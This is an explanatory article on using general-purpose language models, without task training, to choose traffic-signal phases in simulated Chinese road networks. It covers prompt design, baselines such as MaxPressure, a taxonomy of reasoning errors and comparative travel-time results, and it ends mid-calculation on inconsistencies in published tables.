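# Language models as untrained controllers of physical systems: reliability and step-by-step reasoning errors

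## How does a language model choose actions in a control loop?

A controller repeatedly measures a physical system and adjusts it in response. Thermostats and traffic light controllers are examples. Engineers have long built controllers from fixed rules or from equations describing the system, and more recently from small neural networks trained for a single job. In the last few years, researchers have also tried large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from an enormous amount of writing to predict how a text continues. The researchers describe the state of the system in text, ask the model what to do next, and carry out its answer. Often they don't train the model for the task, so it relies on its general training and the instructions in the request.

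Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from traffic signals, where the controller only has to choose which streams of cars get the next green light. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMLight in *Large Language Models as Traffic Signal Control Agents*, and believed it was the first system to have a language model make that choice. Researchers still compare newer systems against it.

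### The junction and its four phases

Two roads cross, one running north–south and the other east–west. Cars arrive from four sides, and each side has one lane for going straight and one for turning left. Right turns are always allowed, so they don't affect the decision.

A signal phase is a set of movements that do not conflict and therefore get a green light together. LLMLight has four phases, named with pairs of letters. The first letter of each pair is the side the cars come from, and the second is T for through or L for left turn. The table gives the four phases and the traffic at one moment in Lai and colleagues' worked example.

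| Phase | Cars that get green | Queued | Approaching, near | Approaching, middle | Approaching, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETWT | through from east and west | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| ELWL | left turns from east and west | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NTST | through from north and south | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| NLSL | left turns from north and south | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A car counts as queued when it moves slower than 0.1 metres per second. The prompt groups the other cars, which are still approaching, by lane segment: near the junction, in the middle, or far away.

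The tests cover parts of two Chinese cities, Jinan (12 junctions) and Hangzhou (16 junctions). The experimenters set each green light to last 30 seconds, followed by 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red in all directions so that the junction can empty. The model therefore makes a decision at each junction every 35 seconds, or about a hundred times an hour. *ProcessLight* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a newer system for the same junctions, uses a 15-second green and makes 180 decisions an hour at each junction, so travel times from the two papers are not directly comparable.

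None of the four phases gives green to streams that cross each other, so a bad choice among them delays people but does not send cars into each other's path.

### One turn of the loop

The loop starts with counting. In the experiments the counts come from CityFlow, an open-source simulator that moves each car along the shortest route to its destination; on a street they would come from cameras or detectors. A small program writes the counts into a text template. This is the observation, the sensor data for one decision. The program adds a description of the task and the list of allowed phases, and sends the whole text, the prompt, to the model. Lai and colleagues write the step as

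$$\pi_i = \mathrm{LLM}(\mathrm{Prompt}(\mathcal{O}_i, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{D}))$$

where $\mathcal{O}_i$ is the observation at junction $i$, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of allowed actions and $\mathcal{D}$ the task description. They call the output $\pi_i$ a policy. In practice it is a passage of reasoning that ends with the name of a phase.

The formula has no term for earlier decisions or neighbouring junctions, so each request uses only the counts at one junction. Zhao and colleagues' prompt also includes queues at neighbouring junctions and a short history of recent phases.

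The model then writes its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of words. Lai and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero for GPT-4, the strongest model they tested. That makes the output steadier, but *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models inside control systems, still lists the possibility of different outputs from identical prompts as a basic property of these models. A program then searches the answer for the tagged phase name and switches the light. It uses only that name, whether or not the reasoning in the rest of the answer is sound.

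Suppose that word is NLSL. Thirty seconds should be enough for the four cars in one left-turn lane and the three in the other to leave. Meanwhile, the five cars waiting to cross from east and west stay where they are. At 11 metres per second, the average approach speed in one version of the prompt, a car covers 330 metres during the green, so at least four of the five approaching cars join the queue. When the next request goes out, ETWT has nine or ten cars waiting and NLSL has few or none. The loop is closed because the last action has shaped the state on which the model must now decide, which doesn't happen with a single exam-style question about a junction.

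A simulation can pause while the model writes, but real traffic keeps moving, so the model's action is based on vehicle counts that are already some seconds old. Du and Chan treat this lag like the delays that control engineers deal with on slow networks. They treat a request that fails or times out as a lost message and keep the last setting in force.

### The LLMLight prompt, part by part

The prompt is about a page long. It first describes the intersection, which has four sides, two lanes on each side, and three segments per lane, and explains the difference between queued and approaching cars. It then lists the car counts for each signal phase. For the NLSL phase, for instance, it names the two lanes, gives the queue as "4 (North), 3 (South), 7 (Total)", and has similar lines for the three segments. The question that follows is which signal will most improve traffic during the next phase.

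According to a note that follows, queued cars matter most for congestion, and cars in distant segments are not urgent because they are unlikely to arrive soon. The note includes the instruction "You MUST pay the MOST attention to lanes with long queue lengths."

The prompt ends with requirements, the first of which is "Let's think step by step." The model must choose one of the listed signals, analyse before it answers, and put its choice between two tags so that a program can find it.

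Reasoning that a model writes out before giving its answer is called chain of thought. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as completing a complex task through intermediate steps. The order matters because the model produces text from beginning to end, so the answer can draw on the analysis only if the analysis comes first, and anything written afterwards could only justify an answer already given.

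The June 2023 version of GPT-4 responded sensibly to this prompt. It went through the queues (5, 2, 0 and 7), identified NLSL as having the most cars, and answered NLSL.

Lai and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same moment with three other prompts. Without the note about queues, it added waiting and approaching cars together as if they were equally urgent, and still chose NLSL. Another prompt prescribes six steps and asks how long the cars in each lane will have waited if they get no green this time. The four cars in the northern left-turn lane have already waited 76 seconds on average, so 30 more seconds make 4 × (76 + 30) = 424 seconds. The totals across lanes, including approaching cars, were 862 seconds for NLSL and 380 for ETWT, so GPT-4 chose NLSL again.

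The remaining version adds a table of the roads by which cars leave and asks the model to avoid sending them into congestion. GPT-4 switched to ETWT, arguing that the left-turning cars of NLSL would run into a crowded road to the south. According to the table in the prompt, those cars leave to the east and west, just like the cars that ETWT releases, and those two roads hold one car in total. Lai and colleagues present the answer as an example of coordinating traffic across the network, but GPT-4's written reasoning relies on a false claim about where the cars go.

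### What "zero-shot" leaves to the model

Lai and colleagues call their method zero-shot, which usually means that the model has had no training on the task and the prompt contains no solved examples. *Prompt to Transfer* (2023), an earlier paper on traffic signals, describes the same idea as adapting to a new task without updating the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

LLMLight meets that definition, but its prompt already contains the queue total for each phase and the rule that long queues come first. The model only has to find the largest of four numbers, which one line of ordinary code can do, and use some judgement in close cases, where one phase has slightly more cars waiting and another has many more about to arrive. Zhao and colleagues put even more into their prompt. It has five decision rules and seven fixed headings for the reasoning, ranks the phases by a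 standard measure of demand, and names the top one. In their published sample answer, the model chooses that phase.

When the prompt states the rule, a good score is mainly evidence that the model can apply that rule to new numbers many times in a row without error, which older models often failed to do. It is much weaker evidence that the model understands traffic.

The queue rule shortened travel times in an experiment where Lai and colleagues had GPT-4 write its policy as a Python function instead of naming a phase. On all five of their real-world data sets, the function written without the rule gave slightly longer travel times than MaxPressure, a simple formula described below, and the function written with the rule gave shorter times than MaxPressure. They concluded that general models lack specialist knowledge of traffic control. *iLLM-TSC* (2024) similarly found, by removing parts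 of a prompt one by one, that hints and a prescribed line of reasoning both helped the model substantially.

In this literature, "zero-shot" can also describe a model that was trained on the task but is tested in a new setting. Zhao and colleagues train their main model on artificial traffic, then run it without further training on traffic from Jinan and Hangzhou, and call this zero-shot. They also run the same tests on general models with no traffic training, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Only the general models' results are zero-shot in the sense that matters for untrained controllers.

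### What the model has to beat

A travel time is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is fixed timing, which runs the phases in a set order for set durations regardless of traffic. According to *Chat2SPaT* (2025), it remains the most common method among traffic agencies because it is cheap and reliable. A random policy, which picks the next phase by chance, is a lower bar, and a controller that does worse than this is using its information in a way that harms performance.

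MaxPressure is a harder test. For each movement, it subtracts the queue on the road beyond the junction from the queue waiting to enter, then gives green to the phase with the highest total. Zhao and colleagues' sample prompt includes a worked case. Four cars wait to turn left from the east and the road they are heading for is clear, so the pressure is 4. No cars wait to go straight on from the east, but ten stand on the road beyond, and the pressure is −3.3. (These figures fit the queue minus a third of the downstream queue, presumably because the road beyond has three lanes.) Summed by phase, ELWL has 4.3, NTST 0.3, NLSL 0 and ETWT −4, so ELWL gets the green. LLMLight's queue rule is close to this formula without the downstream part. A language model that follows the rule faithfully should therefore perform about as well as MaxPressure, and comparing the two tests whether it does any better.

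The strongest competitors are controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A neural network tries out signal phases in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each one, and training gradually adjusts the network to increase that reward. In MPLight, for example, the reward is higher when pressure at the junction is lower. Controllers in the CoLight family also exchange information between neighbouring junctions, which LLMLight does not do.

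Three measures recur in the results, and lower is better for each. Zhao and colleagues define them as follows:

$$\text{ATT} = \frac{\sum_v (a_v - d_v)}{N}, \qquad \text{AWT} = \frac{\sum_v w_v}{N}, \qquad \text{AQL} = \frac{\sum_{t,l} q_{l,t}}{T \times L}$$

Average travel time (ATT) is the mean number of seconds that the $N$ vehicles take to cross the network, where vehicle $v$ departs at time $d_v$ and arrives at time $a_v$. Average waiting time (AWT) is the mean number of seconds $w_v$ that a vehicle spends at or near a standstill. Average queue length (AQL) is the mean queue length $q_{l,t}$ over all $L$ lanes and $T$ time steps.

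The published numbers do not always match the definitions. On the third Jinan data set, 5,494 vehicles pass in an hour, and each waits 185 seconds on average under fixed timing. That means an average of 282 vehicles are waiting at any moment. Zhao and colleagues report the same number as the queue length, so their figure is evidently a total for the network, not an average per lane. Lai and colleagues' waiting times seem to cover less than the wait over a whole trip. Their random policy leaves 687 vehicles queuing on the first Jinan data set, which implies nearly 400 seconds of queuing per vehicle, yet they report an average wait of 99 seconds.

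Travel time is the safest of the three measures to compare, provided that the signal timing is the same. However, a controller can keep the average low by making drivers in a quiet left-turn lane wait at a red light for minutes at a time. Lai and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning systems with good travel times tended to have longer waits.

### Why use a language model, and who switches the light

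Much of the case for using a language model to control traffic signals rests on unplanned events, since a line of code can already find the longest queue. A reinforcement learning controller takes in a fixed list of numbers and has learned from the traffic in its training runs. That list may have no place for an ambulance or a police order to close a turning lane, but anyone can describe either in a sentence added to a prompt. *ReasonLight* (2026) tests both emergency vehicles and temporary traffic regulations. The instructions still matter in such cases. In *iLLM-TSC*, which compared three prompts, the model correctly gave priority to an emergency vehicle with the most detailed one.

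Language also suits the people who run the signals. Junctions with fixed timing usually need several plans for different hours and days, each with many values to type in, and *Chat2SPaT* uses a language model to let engineers manage those plans by chat. A language model can also give reasons that an engineer can check, such as "NLSL has seven queued cars", unlike a neural network that outputs only "phase 4". However, the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the action.

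These advantages do not require the model to choose the phase itself. In LLMLight it does, and its word goes straight to the light. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) instead has a language model adjust a conventional controller when an unforeseen incident occurs, on the grounds that direct control is slow to respond and may be unreliable. Du and Chan recommend this division of labour in general and write it as

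$$u(t) = \kappa\big(x(t);\,\theta(t_k)\big), \qquad t_k \le t < t_{k+1}$$

The conventional control law $\kappa$, written here without the terms for neighbouring systems, computes the action $u$ from the current state $x$, many times a second if necessary. The language model only sets the parameters $\theta$, such as targets and limits, at times $t_k$, which may be seconds or minutes apart. At the junction, $\kappa$ could be MaxPressure and $\theta$ the extra weight that each approach gets while a lane is blocked. *ReasonLight* is somewhere in between, because a reinforcement learning controller proposes a phase and the language model keeps or changes it.

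The effect of a reasoning error depends on how much authority the model has. If the model controls a traffic light directly, one false statement about a queue can give the wrong cars 30 seconds of green. The same error leads to a poor setting when the model acts through a conventional controller.

Language models have so far exercised direct control mostly in simulators. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review from August, classes LLMLight as a closed loop in simulation and finds that established controllers still have authority over real traffic signals. Chinese cities do use AI on real streets. Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) reports that an AI agent draws up signal plans for more than 1,200 junctions in Shanghai. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes a "large model" that generates about 200 timing plans within 50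 seconds, in a system that lengthens green lights by 1 to 15 seconds at 19 junctions. Neither article says whether a language model makes the decisions, and neither describes one that reasons step by step before each green light.

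## What goes wrong in the reasoning behind a single decision?

Three other models from 2023 kept seven queued left-turning cars waiting at the junction where GPT-4 gave them a green light. Lai and colleagues published the final part of each of the three answers to explain why such models controlled traffic badly. The table shows which phase each model chose and the number of approaching cars, summed over all lane segments.

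| Phase | Queued | Approaching | All cars | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETWT | 5 | 5 | 10 | – |
| ELWL | 0 | 1 | 1 | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| NTST | 2 | 7 | 9 | Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B |
| NLSL | 7 | 3 | 10 | GPT-4 |

Under the note in the prompt, which puts long queues first and distant cars last, the answer is NLSL, with ETWT second.

### Three wrong answers

Llama 2 is a family of open models from Meta, and 13B and 70B are model sizes in billions of parameters. The 13B model chose NTST because of a "high number of approaching vehicles". NTST does have the most, but five of its seven approaching cars are in the farthest segment, and the model ignored the note's rule to set that segment aside. In the two nearer segments, NTST has two approaching cars, the same as ETWT. The model also misunderstood the phase it chose, expecting northbound traffic to go before southbound traffic, although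 NTST gives both directions green at once.

Llama-2-70B wrote that NTST "addresses the bottleneck in the through lanes" and lets the most vehicles pass. The counts support neither claim. Of the seven cars queuing in the through lanes, five need ETWT. NTST could release at most nine cars, even if every approaching car arrived during the green, while ETWT and NLSL could each release ten. The model then compared NTST with ELWL, which has a single distant car. The published part of its answer does not mention NLSL.

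The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 chose the signal phase ELWL because it reasoned that the phase with the fewest vehicles and the fewest queued vehicles would improve traffic most. It read the counts correctly and found the smallest, but it should have looked for the largest. None of the 14 queued cars at the junction could move during that green, while NTST would have released two of them and NLSL seven.

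Lai and colleagues attribute the Llama answers to weak knowledge of traffic and poor instruction-following, and describe ChatGPT-3.5's error as a major logical flaw that suggests hallucination. Hallucination usually means output that the input does not support, but here the counts behind the choice were right. A program that only compared the model's numbers with the sensor data would have missed the error.

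The excerpts cannot show how often these errors happen, because there is only one per model and each was picked to illustrate failure. All three models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, which should easily find the largest of four totals in a prompt. The excerpts are still useful as clear examples, because newer models make some of the same kinds of error on harder problems.

### Seven kinds of error

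The next table shows how seven kinds of error would look at this junction. The examples of an ignored rule and an inverted goal come from the real answers above, and the others are invented.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misread state | "Four cars are queuing from the east." (There is one; the four are on the west side.) |
| Wrong count or comparison | "The queues are 5, 0, 2 and 7, so ETWT has the longest." |
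| Rule ignored | NTST, because many cars are approaching |
| Goal inverted | ELWL, because it has the fewest cars |
| Missing constraint | NLSL, although the road that these cars would enter is full |
| Action contradicts reasoning | "NLSL has the longest queue", followed by the tagged answer ETWT |
| Unusable format | "NLST", which is not a phase, or an answer without the tags |

Stronger models also misread the state. GPT-4, for example, sent the left-turning cars south, contradicting the table of exit roads in its prompt. One suspected cause of such errors, and of miscounts, is the models' training data. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between models built around language and the numerical, spatial and time-dependent data of transport.

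A controller can push a system the wrong way because it has the goal backwards or because it is wrong about what the equipment does. The two errors are easy to confuse. ChatGPT-3.5 made the first when it applied its criterion backwards. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a small model made the second, proposing more heating to cool a box. The remedy for the first error is a clearer statement of the objective, while the second requires a description of the equipment.

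Missing constraints are harder to notice because everything the model wrote may be true. For example, in the sample prompt by Zhao and colleagues, phase NLSL has four queued cars and phase NTST has two, so a model that considers only queues would rank NLSL higher. However, 12 cars are standing on the roads beyond NLSL and five on the roads beyond NTST, and taking these into account puts NTST ahead. ELWL leads by either measure, so the omission would not change the choice here, but it would reverse the order of the next two phases.

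*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a case from vehicle planning in which the lost constraint did ruin the result. The user asked for two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel, and the models first planned it that way. After a checking tool reported that the trucks would come too close to each other, the models sometimes changed the plan to send them one at a time. The new plan was safe, the trucks could carry it out, and it passed the tool's check, but the researchers counted it as a failure because the user had asked for the trucks to drive in parallel.

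A model can also choose an action that contradicts its own reasoning. In Østensen and colleagues' tests, a small model wrote that no action was needed but switched on the fan. Larger models sometimes do the same in other kinds of work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which studies language-model agents that carry out investigations, reports that this mismatch made up 13.2% of the failures it classified, not of all decisions. None of those agents controlled physical equipment.

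Format errors are the most mundane of the seven, but they can stop a controller altogether, because the program that switches the light accepts only phase names it recognises. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) found errors of format or invented vocabulary in 4.5% to 24% of plans by Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, depending on the set of tests. The study's evaluation program could also be at fault. In three of the four sets, it rejected 1% to 2.7% of the plans from a more tightly controlled system, although those plans followed the grammar and vocabulary in the prompt.

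A single answer can contain several of these errors, and the first may cause the rest. If a model misreads a queue, its comparison will probably be wrong too, and it may then pick a phase that follows logically from the wrong comparison. The count of each error type therefore depends on whether researchers count every error or only the first.

### Errors in writing signal plans

*Chat2SPaT* sorts the errors language models make when writing traffic-signal plans into three groups. An engineer describes a fixed-time plan in ordinary words, the model converts the description into structured data, and conventional code calculates the timing of every light. The model receives no traffic counts and does not choose in real time which traffic gets the next green light.

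The test set has 306 descriptions in English and Chinese, 188 of them for new plans and 118 for changes to existing ones. The researchers ran each case three times. A plan counted as correct only if it had the right phases and every light showed the right colour in every second of the cycle.

| Model | Correct plans, all cases | English cases | Chinese cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 91.8% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
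| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 90.4% | 86.3% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.1% | 86.1% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.1% | 81.8% | 90.2% |

The first group consists of formatting errors. A model might list the stages of a plan correctly but omit the label that marks them as stages, or leave out one layer of a nested list.

The second group, which the researchers call overthinking, consists of calculations that nobody requested. If the engineer gave a start and an end time for a phase, a model sometimes calculated the duration too, and could get it wrong. The code can't easily distinguish that number in the output from one the engineer supplied. The researchers dealt with this by ignoring the duration whenever a start and an end time are also present. At a live junction, a model might similarly add up the queues again when the prompt already contains the total, and get a different number.

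The third group of errors is misunderstandings. Smaller models had more trouble following how a plan was organised and which phases belonged together. In one potentially dangerous mistake, models sometimes paired pedestrians on the northern crossing with northbound traffic, which drives over that crossing, instead of with east–west traffic going straight on. The prompt stated the correct pairing, but the researchers suspect that the shared word "north" misled the models. They solved the problem by having the model write "default" and letting the code fill in the right phase.

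The accuracy figures in the table are for the whole system, including the code that repairs common formatting and overthinking errors, so the models' raw output was less accurate. The researchers do not count the errors in each group. Because the code already handles many of the other errors, they infer that misunderstanding causes most of Qwen3-32B's lower accuracy. Even with the repairs, the best model got about one plan in twelve wrong. An engineer can correct such a plan before it is used on the street, but with a live controller there are only seconds to correct it.

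### Which errors are visible at the time?

A program can detect an unusable format from the answer alone. It can often detect a contradiction too, by comparing the phase the reasoning supports with the phase in the tag.

The program also needs the observation to find a misread state or a wrong comparison. Zhao and colleagues have their model write its claims in a fixed notation, such as "[ETWT][Queue Length] > [NTST][Queue Length]", which code can compare with the sensor data. This claim is true at the junction above, since five is more than two. Llama-2-70B's claim of a "bottleneck in the through lanes" is much harder to check, because a program would first need a definition of a bottleneck.

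Even precise claims can be awkward to check. Zhao and colleagues' sample answer includes the claim that ELWL has the longest average wait of the four phases. The recent history in the prompt shows 0.4 minutes for both ELWL and NLSL, so a program that used only these rounded figures would find a tie. Weighting each movement's wait by its vehicle count gives averages of about 0.43 minutes for ELWL and 0.37 for NLSL, so the claim is probably true.

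Similar checks work outside traffic. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) studied agents that move objects between bins. Scripts used the logged state and the known limits on each agent to label every error, such as trying to take an object from a bin that did not contain it or that the agent could not reach. No human or second model had to judge the errors.

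Comparing the reasoning with the instructions can reveal an ignored rule or an inverted goal. Comparing it with the sensor data may not, since ChatGPT-3.5 made this kind of error even though its counts were correct. A check catches a missing constraint only if it covers that constraint. In the truck example, the tool checked for collisions but not for driving in parallel. LLMLight's basic prompt has no data on the roads beyond the junction, so neither the model nor a reader of its answer can tell from that prompt whether the released cars will have somewhere to go.

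Whether a phase was the best choice depends on what the traffic does next. NLSL is correct under the stated rule, but ETWT has five queued cars and five more on the way, and a simulation might favour it. To label the best phase for their training data, Zhao and colleagues had to simulate the whole network for a fixed period once for each possible phase, with the other junctions following the same baseline policy in every run. They labelled the phase with the best result, such as the lowest average queue, as the correct answer. A controller on a street cannot try all four phases over the same 30 seconds, although it could use a simulator to estimate the outcomes.

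Some reasoning errors occur in predicting what happens next. *OmniTraffic* (2026) gives models two consecutive images of traffic and asks which of several images follows. In one published example, Gemini-3-Pro followed the motion of one conspicuous vehicle and chose wrongly, while Qwen3-VL-235B worked out how vehicles in several lanes would change together. Gemini gave a plausible account of that one vehicle but used it to predict the whole scene, an error that checking the current positions would not have revealed.

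A model can therefore choose a good action through faulty reasoning, or reason soundly and still choose a bad one. Without the note about queues, GPT-4 still chose NLSL, but it did so by adding up all the cars. NLSL and ETWT tie at ten cars each by that method, so choosing the right phase is no evidence that the method was sound. A model can also read every number correctly, follow its instructions, and release cars into a jam that was not in the prompt.

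### How often do recent models make these errors?

Few error counts exist for 2025 and 2026 models in live control, and those available do not separate the seven kinds of error. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (2025) reports hallucinations in 558 of 6,048 signal-control interactions, but counts incoherent, repetitive and constraint-violating outputs together. Zhao and colleagues plot the average number of false claims during training but do not divide them by type. Østensen and colleagues (July 2026) print examples of reasoning beside the state and the action, but most of their models are small, and error rates cannot be calculated from the examples.

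*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) comes closest to giving a rate of reasoning errors in live signal decisions. Its system uses a conventional neural network to predict traffic and calls on a language model when conditions are complex or abnormal. An explanation counted as valid if it agreed with both the observed traffic and the final signal action. By this test, 93.5% of explanations were valid when demand was balanced, 91.7% when one direction was busy, and 89.6% during sudden surges, when the system also called on the language model most often. The figures don't show whether the model misread the traffic or contradicted itself in the invalid cases.

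*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more detailed breakdown of errors, but for puzzles. It tests models on Petri nets, which are diagrams that engineers use to describe systems with many parts, such as factories and communication protocols. Tokens sit in places, and each permitted step removes tokens from some places and adds them to others. In a traffic queue, for example, the tokens would be cars, and a green light would be the step that moves them. The benchmark's nets are abstract and randomly generated, though, and the models' answers don't control anything physical.

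The best result came from GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. It got 96.4% of the easy questions right and 77.8% of the hard ones. At medium effort it got 82.7% and 31.3%. Random guessing would get about 25%. These problems are much harder than finding the longest of four queues, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often a current model would fail at LLMLight's junction.

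To find where the reasoning went wrong, Koussios and colleagues collected 2,960 wrong answers from 36 combinations of model and effort setting. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol looked for the earliest mistake in each, and a person merged the resulting categories into five. A new agent then reclassified all the cases from scratch.

Three of the five categories closely match errors at the junction. In one, the model misread the net or applied a step wrongly, so it misjudged the state. In another, it made a mistake in counting, comparing or removing duplicates. In a third, its reasoning supported the correct answer but it reported a different one. In the other two, which concern longer chains of events, the model overlooked a possible course of events or drew a general conclusion that its facts did not justify.

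Higher reasoning effort went with fewer errors in counting, in searching for possible events and in general conclusions, but the number of cases in which the model misread the net or applied a step wrongly stayed about the same. Misreadings and wrongly applied steps were also the most common errors when the model had to find the shortest sequence of steps to a target, which requires it to update the state after each step. If the same holds in control, letting a model think for longer may not stop it from misreading the current state. This possibility deserves attention but is far from settled. The researchers took at most three wrong answers for each combination of model setting, difficulty, task and answer type, so the proportions are not error rates, and no human checked all the labels.

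Format errors still occur. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, failed to give a usable answer far more often than any other model in the benchmark, mostly because the scoring program could not extract a final answer from its text. When Koussios and colleagues switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's internal reasoning, it still wrote long explanations, but it often stated intermediate counts without working them out and then based its answer on them. In a controller's log, a queue length invented this way would look like a real sensor reading until someone checked it against the sensor data.

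## How well do untrained models run traffic signals over time?

LLMLight makes more than 1,200 decisions an hour across the 12 junctions of the Jinan network. A single wrong choice does little harm, because the model can let the waiting cars through at the next decision. Repeated errors can do much more damage, and only a full run shows whether they do.

### An hour in Jinan

Lai and colleagues gave the same prompt to general models of very different sizes, none trained on traffic signals, and let each one control the whole network for a simulated hour. The table compares their results on the first Jinan data set, which has 6,295 vehicles, with those of three conventional baselines. Waiting time here means the average time vehicles queue at a junction.

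| Controller | Average travel time (s) | Average waiting time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 275 | 47 |
| MaxPressure | 282 | 45 |
| Llama3-70B | 290 | 61 |
| Qwen2-72B | 292 | 59 |
| Llama2-70B | 353 | 86 |
| Fixed timing | 482 | 71 |
| Llama2-13B | 509 | 170 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 537 | 156 |
| Random policy | 598 | 99 |
| Qwen2-7B | 619 | 469 |
| Llama3-8B | 983 | 831 |
| Llama2-7B | 1,116 | 896 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 1,306 | 953 |

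GPT-4 beat MaxPressure by about 2%, and two open models with around 70 billion parameters came within 4% of it. Four small models did worse than a policy that picks phases at random, and travel time under the smallest was more than double that policy's.

ChatGPT-3.5 did better than the random policy but worse than fixed timing, which ignores the traffic altogether. In the previous section's example, it gave the green light to the phase with the fewest cars. It can't have done that at every decision, because a controller that always does so performs far worse than the random policy, as a calculation below shows.

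Most of the 275 seconds for GPT-4 is driving time, which signals cannot shorten. Lai and colleagues report an average of 161 queuing vehicles during GPT-4's hour, which works out to 92 seconds of queuing per vehicle (161 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 6,295 vehicles). The same calculation gives 98 seconds for MaxPressure, about 6 more than GPT-4, and 393 for the random policy.

The worst scores probably understate how badly those controllers did. If vehicles entered at a steady rate for an hour and none left, the average vehicle would have spent 1,800 seconds in the network by the end of the test. A mean of 1,306 seconds is much closer to that limit than to a normal trip, so many vehicles must still have been stuck at the end, assuming the simulator includes their time so far in the mean. A longer test with the same traffic would raise this score further but hardly change GPT-4's.

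Results on the first Hangzhou data set are similar. The times were 319 seconds for GPT-4, 325 for MaxPressure, 621 for the random policy, and 1,125 for Qwen2-0.5B. The order of the weaker models is less consistent between cities. Llama2-13B did better than the random policy in Jinan but worse in Hangzhou, at 723 seconds.

### Later models

*A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* compares a trained system called HeraldLight with a longer list of general models. On the first Jinan data set, GPT-4o-mini took 275 seconds, ERNIE-4.0 took 276, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 both took 277. Not all of the recent commercial models were competent controllers. Spark-Lite took 569 seconds, about the same as the random policy's 584, and Hunyuan-Lite took 1,136.

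Two further studies use shorter green lights of 15 seconds. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six general models alongside its own trained one. Zhao and colleagues tested general models inside ProcessLight, whose prompt contains much more guidance than LLMLight's. The next table compares each model with the MaxPressure result from the same paper, on the third Jinan data set and the first Hangzhou one. A negative number means the model was faster than MaxPressure.

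| Test | Green | Model | Jinan 3 | Hangzhou 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLight | 30 s | GPT-4 | −0.4% | −2.0% |
| | | Llama3-70B | +2.2% | +0.2% |
| | | ChatGPT-3.5 | +89% | +42% |
| HeraldLight | 30 s* | DeepSeek-R1 | −1.5% | −4.1% |
| | | GPT-4o-mini | −1.7% | −3.7% |
| | | ChatGPT-3.5 | +8.7% | −0.2% |
| | | Hunyuan-Lite | +342% | +289% |
| Traffic-R1 | 15 s | Llama3.3-70B | −0.9% | −2.8% |
| | | GPT-4o | +5.4% | −3.1% |
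| | | DeepSeek-R1 | +6.7% | −3.8% |
| | | GPT-3.5-turbo | +40% | +1.3% |
| ProcessLight | 15 s | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4.3% | −6.3% |
| | | Qwen3-32B | −1.4% | −1.7% |
| | | Qwen2.5-3B | +9.8% | +2.9% |

The experiments include both fixed 30-second green lights and variable ones of up to 40 seconds. The general models score similarly to controllers that use fixed green times.

The stronger models all finish within 7% of MaxPressure, some ahead and some behind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, has the largest lead. It took 285 seconds on Jinan 3, compared with 298 for MaxPressure and 327 for Qwen2.5-3B.

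That lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues repeated the Hangzhou 1 test with five random seeds, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 326 seconds with a standard deviation of 3.5 seconds. MaxPressure took 344 seconds every time. The cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 324 seconds, so these results don't suggest that the larger version controls this traffic better.

### Why the raw times do not compare across papers

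MaxPressure is a fixed formula, but its time on Jinan 3 was 266 seconds in LLMLight's tests, 298 in ProcessLight's and 246 in those of Zou and colleagues. Different green times explain some of this variation. Five seconds of yellow and red follow every green, which is a seventh of the total time with 30-second greens but a quarter with 15-second ones. Green times can't explain the gap between ProcessLight's result and that of Zou and colleagues, because both studies describe 15-second greens, the same clearance times and the same simulator.

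The trained baselines differ even more between the two studies. Advanced-CoLight, a reinforcement learning controller, took 286 seconds on Jinan 3 in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 343 in Zou and colleagues'. In both studies it was trained on an artificial network of 16 junctions and then ran in Jinan without further training. The two results therefore support very different conclusions about how well reinforcement learning transfers to new streets.

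Studies of language models also differ in the prompt and the model version. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 537 seconds on Jinan 1 in LLMLight's tests, 337 in Zou and colleagues', and 316 in HeraldLight's. LLMLight and HeraldLight reported nearly identical scores for MaxPressure, so roads and traffic don't explain the gap between them. LLMLight specifies the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, and a later version may have been better or another prompt may have suited the model more. GPT-4 scored 275 in LLMLight and 277 in HeraldLight, which suggests that weak models depend far more on such details than strong ones do.

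The tables also contain mistakes. ProcessLight's first two Jinan columns appear to be swapped for some of the rows, and simple arithmetic shows it. The total time that all vehicles spend waiting equals the average wait times the number of vehicles $N$. It also equals the average number of waiting vehicles times the 3,600 seconds of the test. Therefore

$$N = \frac{3600 \times \text{AQL}}{\text{AWT}}$$

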